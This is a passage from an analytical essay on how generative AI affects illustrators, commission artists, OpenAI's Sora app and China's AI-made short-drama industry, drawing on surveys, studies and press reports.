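Later evidence on the same software comes from Pixiv, the largest sharing site for anime and manga art, where illustrators can turn followers into paying subscribers or clients. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares the site's illustrators with its comic artists before and after NovelAI launched the generator. A comic needs the same character to look the same in every panel, which the software did badly. In November 2022, about 22 percent of new illustrations were AI-generated, compared with 4 percent of comics.

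Illustrators who didn't use AI posted about 10 percent fewer works after the launch than they otherwise would have. The fall was 14 percent among those who linked to a commercial site, such as one selling subscriptions. Their posts also got fewer bookmarks. Illustrators who drew characters from franchises popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, cut back more. The most exposed illustrators spread their work over more franchises and avoided the descriptive tags that AI users favoured, much as stock sellers without AI moved into niches.

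Kim and colleagues didn't measure income, so their results don't directly contradict the rise in spending on Mihuashi. But many illustrators find paying customers through attention on Pixiv, and they got less of it.

Fewer than 0.5 percent of Pixiv's established creators took up AI as their main tool, so most of the AI pictures there probably came from newcomers. On Mihuashi, however, newcomers won hardly any orders. Anyone can upload a picture to Pixiv, but a customer on Mihuashi has to choose the artist, and usually looks at their earlier work first.

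### Proving that a person drew it

Some Chinese customers now pay extra for pictures they believe a person drew, though they are often unsure. Makridis (2026) argues in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* that if audiences value human work, credible proof of origin has economic value. A community of people who commission anime-style characters, many of them through Mihuashi, invented a livestreamed drawing bet called an "AI duidu" to get that proof.

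In *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 women aged 18 to 32 who had taken part in these bets. Eleven had been accusers, five had been intermediaries and three had been accused; two of the women had played two roles. Customers in this community buy portraits of characters they invented or love, for a birthday or a profile picture. They value the artist's effort and their conversations with her, and they worry that artists will feed their character designs into an AI model without asking.

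An accusation of AI use usually starts when somebody notices suspicious details in a picture, such as an extra finger, a warped eyelash or a necklace chain that breaks off where it meets the beads. A style unlike the artist's earlier work also raises suspicion, and sometimes the platform flags the image. Most people who have doubts keep quiet. When someone does speak up, a rude or defiant reply from the artist tends to bring more people into the dispute.

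Either side can then propose a bet, typically for two or three times the price of the commission, and an intermediary holds the money. The artist draws a new picture on a livestream, on a subject that the accuser usually reveals only after the stream starts. Often one camera shows the screen and another shows her hands and desk. Streams usually last about two hours, though some have lasted all night. Afterwards, artists certified by a platform and customers with a record of spending vote on whether she used AI for the disputed picture. In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided that the artist had.

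The voters look for the artist's habits, such as how she sketches, builds up colour and handles hair or faces. They also check whether an odd mistake in the disputed picture appears in her other pictures. Most people in the community no longer trust recordings of the drawing process, because they think AI can fake them.

The vote measures whether the artist can draw as well as the disputed picture, and in a similar way. It catches people who sold pictures far beyond their own ability, but not a skilled artist who used AI to save time, because she can draw the picture when challenged. One interviewee described a well-known artist in this position, whom many people still suspected after he had shown that he could do the work. An artist might also pass the test by hiring someone else to draw.

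An honest artist can fail a livestreamed drawing test. One artist accused of using AI drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked her, and was unhappy with the result. Artists avoid correcting a line in case it looks suspicious, and one stream limited toilet breaks to five minutes. Another accused artist thought she only had to finish the drawing, and learned after losing that a vote decided the bet. Refusing the test also looks bad, and people often take withdrawal as a confession.

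Accusers win most of these bets. One interviewee guessed that only ten or twenty artists had ever cleared themselves, and another thought the number was low because people rarely challenge artists without good reason. None of the interviewees had taken part in a bet that the artist won, so the study can't show how often the vote is wrong. Losing artists face blacklists and lost commissions. Artists who win get the accuser's stake but have no reliable way to repair their reputation. After a bet that never reached a verdict, one accused artist went to the police over the online abuse she received.

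Many interviewees nevertheless defend the practice as a deterrent. They see no better way to settle such a dispute, since people often can't tell from the finished picture alone whether AI made it. In one experiment that Shen and colleagues cite, 12,500 people sorted AI images from real ones with about 62 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Artists elsewhere have similar worries, though without the betting. One respondent to the survey in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) now records most of her work as she makes it, for fear of being falsely accused of using AI. Recording takes little effort on a tablet. The fear may do more harm by discouraging experimentation, because an artist who changes her style now has to explain the change.

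### What artists accept and refuse

Artists disagree about AI more than the public argument suggests. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) reanalysed an earlier survey of 252 practising artists in the United States. Sixty saw AI only as a threat to art workers, 44 saw it only as a positive development for art, and 55 saw it as both. Most of the remaining 93 were neutral on at least one of the two questions. Among artists who had used AI image tools, 30 percent saw both a threat and a benefit, compared with 11 percent of those who hadn't.

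The respondents agreed more about how companies train AI. Eighty-one percent wanted AI companies to be required to disclose in detail the art they train on. But only 44 percent thought they should own an AI picture made in their style, and a fifth would let companies train on their work for free.

Jiang and colleagues found much stronger opposition. They surveyed 378 professional visual artists, most of them in the United States, between October 2025 and January 2026. Ninety-nine percent disliked generative AI, and 88 percent never used it to make images for their work. More than half said it had reduced their income.

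The two surveys reached different people. Jiang and colleagues recruited most respondents through artists' online networks, and they acknowledge that a survey about AI's effects on work probably attracted people with grievances. In the other survey, most respondents were painters, photographers or writers, and only six were illustrators, the group that depends most on commissions. The stronger opposition among illustrators and designers may therefore reflect real exposure to AI's effects on their work as well as how the researchers recruited them.

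Jiang and colleagues asked artists about particular uses of AI, which the survey of 252 artists didn't cover. Their respondents' comments suggest that AI bothers artists less the further its use is from drawing. Some use it to find marketing keywords for Amazon or to transcribe meetings. A handful use the Photoshop tools that extend a picture's edges or fill gaps. Several had tried image generators and stopped, either because the results were unusable or because they learned that the companies had trained on artists' work without permission.

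The Chinese commission community has no agreed list of acceptable uses of AI. Its members disagree about using it for brainstorming, pose references and tracing, and tend to ask whether human skill and judgement remained central. Nearly all object to artists selling generated pictures as hand-drawn, because customers don't get what they paid for.

Some artists use AI without wanting to. For *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed and interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025, 13 of whom stayed to the end. Most resisted AI at first, then adopted it reluctantly, often because their peers had, and later reconsidered what kind of work they wanted to do. Their worries about copyright grew as the tools spread. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, employees of large companies often reported pressure from managers to use AI, while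 freelancers more often had clients who forbade it.

### Two kinds of purchase

Among the freelancers' clients, too, some are buying a person's work and others only an image. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that her publishing clients strictly enforce a ban on AI, while advertising is laxer. Clients who forbid AI often cite copyright, confidentiality or their reputation. An advertising agency that only needs a striking picture is in much the same position as a stock buyer, even if it hires an illustrator to make one.

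On Mihuashi, too, many of the customers who arrived in 2022 with cheap personal orders may have wanted only the picture. They can now generate it themselves, which would leave the customers who care who drew it. If so, their departure has made the commission market both smaller and stricter, and the remaining illustrators have more reason to advertise that they don't use AI. One illustrator surveyed by Jiang and colleagues said that the spread of AI art "just brought me more customers".

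The stock market is more open than commissioned work to a newcomer who can't draw. The library labels her pictures and pays her the same rate as everybody else, and buyers judge only whether an image suits them. But her advantage is small, because other newcomers and the buyers themselves can make similar pictures. She has the same problem if she takes commissions and is open about using AI. She can earn the higher commission price only by pretending to have drawn the pictures herself, which the livestreamed bet is meant to expose.

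A newcomer who can draw is in a harder position than an established illustrator. Customers who doubt that an artist drew a picture compare it with the artist's earlier work, and she has little to show them. She also learns by changing her style, which also makes people suspicious.

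## Short video: OpenAI's Sora app and AI-made serial dramas

Generative AI ought to make the biggest difference in film, where the barrier was higher than in illustration. An illustrator needs a tablet and years of practice, but a filmed scene also needs actors, a camera, lights, a set and an editor. OpenAI's Sora app let anyone make a clip by typing a sentence. In China, teams of every size use similar software to make serial dramas for phones. The figures for these dramas are much better than those for Sora, though many come from state media and from firms with a stake in the industry.

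### The Sora app

OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025 with a new video model that also generated speech and sound effects, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Users could remix each other's clips, which appeared in a vertical feed like TikTok's. They could also scan their faces and put realistic versions of themselves into videos. OpenAI called this feature "cameos" until a legal dispute with the company Cameo forced it to change the name, according to MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App Following Six Months of Controversy*.

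Users needed an invitation and an iPhone at first, yet the Sora app had 100,000 downloads on its first day and reached a million sooner than ChatGPT's app, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success*. Monthly downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November, then fell by 32 percent in December and another 45 percent in January. They were about 1.1 million in February.

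Downloads count only new users, so this drop doesn't show that existing users had lost interest, as press reports suggested. The November total also included Android phones, so a one-off wave of new users may have raised the peak. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* puts the app at about 5 million monthly users. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many people stayed, or how many made clips rather than only watching them. The best evidence of weak commitment is how little users spent. ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months* reports about $2.1 million in purchases, which is less than 30 cents for each of the roughly 8 million downloads between November and February.

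OpenAI said it restricted the use of public figures' likenesses without consent, but deepfakes of celebrities, politicians and historical figures soon filled the app. Some of their families objected, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI discontinues Sora* (2026). Copyright owners objected too, and OpenAI eventually negotiated a deal in which Disney would license more than 200 characters to it and invest $1 billion in the company. The deal collapsed before any money changed hands, when OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close the app, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

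The app went offline on 26 April. OpenAI closed it because it used too much computing power, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*. Suppose a clip costs 50 cents to generate. Each view costs 25 cents if only the maker and a friend watch it, but a two-hundredth of a cent if 10,000 people do. An app whose users mostly want to make clips is therefore expensive to run unless they pay or a few of their clips attract many viewers. TikTok avoids the cost of generating clips because its users film most of their videos themselves.

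People who did want to watch AI clips could see them on TikTok and Instagram, which together had billions of users. Altman himself got drawn in while researching TikTok for Sora. He scrolled for three hours one Saturday and then deleted the app.

Sora may return for a different audience. In October 2026 OpenAI was negotiating to transfer it to a start-up co-founded by Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head, Bill Peebles, which would sell it to film-makers. The two sides hadn't settled the terms, according to *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026).

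### How a team makes an AI drama

A micro-drama is a serial made for phones, usually in episodes of a minute or two that end on a cliffhanger. Viewers typically get the first episodes free and then pay, or watch advertisements instead. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) describes how Qidian Interactive, a studio in Wuxi, makes them with its own system:

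1. An employee types the word "script", and the software returns an outline based on recent online trends and popular dramas. A team leader checks it before the software writes dialogue and storyboards.
2. Artists generate the characters, costumes, locations and lighting, and store them for reuse.
3. They place the characters and objects in a three-dimensional space, so that the video model knows where each belongs in a shot.
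4. They write a prompt that divides the scene second by second and specifies the lens, the camera movement and the action. They change it until the shot works, which can take hours or days.
5. Another model checks the result against more than ten criteria, including whether the cliffhanger is strong enough and whether the content might fail official review.

The company wants every employee to be able to make a drama alone. But many of the people who built the system came from animation, lighting and cinematography. One of them, Ma Shuan, worked in film production for nearly two decades, including on the science-fiction film *The Wandering Earth*. So a beginner who uses such a system relies on the skills of people like Ma.

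The stories also follow a formula. Chen Lanyi, a producer with several hits, describes an episode that opens with a visual hook in the first three seconds, puts the hero under pressure until about the 20th second, delivers the payoff before the 65th, and ends with a cliffhanger that lasts until the 90th. She advises makers to choose fantasy and avoid long emotional conversations between two characters, according to 乐, 吕 and 陈 (2026), in *AI短剧狂潮下的“内卷”真相，1000部AI漫剧仅1部爆款*, a report for the business outlet Yicai.

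### What a minute costs

*Guixu*, a science-fiction series that one person made without formal film training, cost about 2,000 yuan ($300) a minute in computing power, according to Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026). Its 12 episodes run about eight minutes each, so the computing cost about 192,000 yuan in total, almost all of the reported 200,000-yuan budget. That budget evidently leaves out most of the creator's own time.

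Xinhua reports that a comparable filmed production could cost up to 100 times more. The gap is smaller for ordinary short dramas. Early in 2026, a premium AI series cost about a tenth as much as a filmed one. A producer told 乐 and colleagues that by August, as makers competed on picture quality, the cost of AI drama had risen from 1,000 yuan a minute to between 3,000 and 5,000. He estimated that a good filmed series cost from several hundred thousand to more than a million yuan, and an AI one from just over 100,000 to 500,000. If a filmed series runs for 100 minutes and costs between 500,000 and a million yuan, that is 5,000 to 10,000 yuan a minute. Comparing the low and high ends of the two per-minute ranges, AI may now save only 40 to 50 percent on a drama that consists mostly of indoor conversation.

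The saving is much larger for battles, monsters and ancient cities, which probably helps explain what the makers choose. Fantasy attracts 82 percent of the AI drama audience but 35 percent of the short-drama audience as a whole, according to *QuestMobile 2026年短剧营销行业报告* (杨, 2026).

### Half a million titles

China released about 550,000 short dramas in the first ten months of 2026, 17 times as many as in the whole of 2025, and AI made more than 94 percent of them. Only the number of filmed dramas is in serious doubt. Beijing Review's *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas* (2026) gives 86,000 for the second quarter, while the monthly counts in the Yicai report imply about 5,000. The lower number is far more likely, because 86,000 would be about 16 percent of the ten-month total, and filmed dramas made up less than 6 percent of it.

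Unlike AI songs, AI dramas have a large audience. Hongguo, a free drama app owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, had 168 million daily users in July. Its users spent more time on AI dramas than on filmed ones in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *红果每5个用户4个看AI内容，AI短剧上半年观看时长超真人* (2026). Part of the difference may be that Deezer doesn't recommend AI songs, while ByteDance has a strong incentive to promote AI dramas, since it also owns the leading video model, Seedance.

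AI still gets a smaller share of viewing than of output. If AI's lead on Hongguo was narrow, the few filmed dramas and the back catalogue together accounted for nearly half of viewing time. 乐 and colleagues also report that AI titles are much rarer in viewing charts than among new releases. But the trend favours AI. Filmed dramas filled all ten places in Hongguo's chart of popular titles on 19 March and four by 20 July.

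Users of short-drama apps also return to them often, opening them an average of 126 times in May and spending 26.9 hours on them, more than users of ordinary online video. These figures include filmed dramas, so they measure short-drama viewing in general, which increasingly includes AI titles.

### Few titles pay

Most AI dramas don't break even. About 221,900 came out in the first half of 2026, and 1,055 of them passed 100 million views. The analytics firm DataEye puts the break-even point at 50 million views, which only 1.3 percent reach.

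Much of this is because platforms now pay less. An ordinary drama used to earn 800 to 1,000 yuan per 10,000 views and now may earn 100, according to a long-time industry worker whom 乐 and colleagues interviewed. Many platforms have also stopped guaranteeing a minimum payment. The table applies those rates to a series that cost 500,000 yuan, the top of the range for AI dramas.

| Payment per 10,000 views | Views needed to recover 500,000 yuan |
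|---|---|
| 1,000 yuan | 5 million |
| 800 yuan | 6.25 million |
| 100 yuan | 50 million |

At the new rate, the answer matches DataEye's benchmark. A cheaper series needs fewer views, but a maker who spends 200,000 yuan still needs 20 million. Only about one AI drama in 18 reaches 10 million.

The average number of new plays per AI comic drama (an animated serial adapted to the same format) rose from 789,000 in January to 4.13 million in June, according to 中国证券报 (2026), so AI has not simply spread a fixed audience over more titles. The newspaper credits hits with raising quality overall. But a few enormous hits would raise the average even if the typical drama drew fewer viewers than before, and the break-even figures suggest that this is closer to what happened.

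DataEye estimates that the AI drama market was worth more than 22 billion yuan ($3.3 billion) in the first five months of the year. ByteDance is well placed to profit because it owns Hongguo, the short-video app Douyin, Seedance and the rights to many of the novels that makers adapt. 巨潮WAVE (2026), in *红果短剧掀了所有人的桌子*, puts Hongguo's advertising revenue at around 20 billion yuan and complains that the platform leaves drama makers very little.

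### Amateurs and studios

Some of the hits do come from people with no background in film.

| Series | Who made it | Reported cost | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Armed into the Song Dynasty* | Six people, including a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery worker | Not reported | Over 4 billion views |
| *Guixu* | One person without formal film training | About 200,000 yuan | 100 million views |
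| *Through the Classic of Mountains and Seas* | "A Yan", an office worker with a civil engineering background | Just over 10,000 yuan | 1 million followers gained, 4.5 million likes for the top episode |
| *The Inverse Zone* | Three people in their twenties, at least one of whom studied directing | 4,000 to 5,000 yuan for a typical episode | Over 1 million likes for each of the first three episodes |

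The view counts look less enormous when divided by episode. *Armed into the Song Dynasty* has 4 billion views across 1,000 episodes, or about 4 million an episode. That is still a very large audience for a team whose lead planner, Zhang Hansheng, is 54 and taught himself to generate video.

A Yan fits Altman's description of an "idea guy" better than anyone else in these cases. For two months he wrote his own prompts and got almost nothing usable. Then he switched to software that turns a plain description, such as hundreds of swords attacking monsters, into the technical language of film. He now earns several times his office salary from videos, though his boss persuaded him to keep the job on flexible terms. His characters include the Monkey King and other figures Chinese audiences have known since childhood, so he didn't have to get people interested in a new hero.

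Hu Hai of *The Inverse Zone* had film training but no money for a crew. Li and Li (2026) report in *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China’s screen industry* that his team uses AI to generate the pictures and basic voices, but handles the script, camera direction and final editing itself. AI removed the barrier of equipment without replacing his craft, and the same is probably true for many trained people who could never afford to film.

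There seems to be no public count of how many hits came from amateurs. Reporters seek out successes like the former delivery worker, and nobody profiles the thousands of beginners whose dramas failed. Established companies have moved in quickly, and 中国证券报 carries a forecast that leading firms will hold more than 70 percent of the market. People's Daily Online's *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026) reports that Cai Yiming, a technology executive in animation, doubts that one person working alone can avoid making the repetitive, low-quality work that now floods the platforms. He sells a rival approach, but the break-even rate supports his view.

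Filmed drama had also given newcomers a way in, as actors, but many have lost that work. Liu Yuzhan, a former actor, now works as a delivery driver, according to *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026). Some companies offer to buy actors' likenesses for AI dramas, but an actress told 乐 and colleagues that the companies mostly want people who are already famous.

### Whether viewers know

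Oksana, a 26-year-old actress who lost most of her work to AI dramas, watches them anyway. She calls them "truly good" and falls asleep with the sound on, though she also finds them formulaic and, after a while, tiresome. *Romance and suspense are carrying Chinese AI micro-dramas abroad* (Huang, 2026) describes a woman on the Shanghai metro who said that nearly everything in her feed had AI-generated faces, though it was hard to tell without looking closely. A student in New York took one series for a Hollywood trailer until he learned otherwise.

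Three viewers prove little, but market figures give some support. Most new dramas are AI-made, and two apps devoted to AI-made comic dramas had 39 million and 10 million monthly users in May. Most of these people probably know they aren't watching filmed actors. They seem to accept AI in a free, fast fantasy serial, even though people in label experiments rated AI-labelled work lower. They may still value it less than they would a filmed version, since watching a free episode doesn't show what someone would have paid.

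Audiences were less accepting of AI-made work when they had to buy a ticket. *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, which its makers billed as China's first AI feature film for cinemas, took only 1.8 million yuan in its first three weeks, though a single film could fail for many reasons. Audience acceptance also remains an obstacle abroad, according to Yicai Global's *AI Cuts Costs in USD6 Billion Overseas Short Drama Market* (2026).

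### Making and watching

Ordinary people made videos with Sora, but there is no good evidence that an audience stayed. The Chinese dramas have viewers who come back, but most of them don't make dramas themselves. A Yan, the maker of *Guixu* and the Song Dynasty team were beginners whose work large numbers of strangers chose to watch. They show that beginners can reach an audience, though about 99 in 100 titles in this market lose money.

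Demand for making AI video outlasted Sora. By April 2026, more than 60 million creators had used Kling, a Chinese video generator, to make more than 600 million videos. That averages about ten each since its release in 2024, though most people probably made fewer because heavy users raise the average. Kling still took in more than 650 million yuan in the first quarter, so a tool can make money even if many people only try it briefly, as long as enough others, including studios, pay to use it for work.

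A serial gives viewers a reason to return, which a single clip doesn't. The Song Dynasty team can release 100 episodes a week and adjusts the story to viewers' comments, and millions of people have signed up for seasons that don't exist yet. One sentence is enough to generate a scene, but a weekly serial also takes a plot, recurring characters and steady work. Six amateurs have managed this with AI, though they could not have paid the crew needed to film it.
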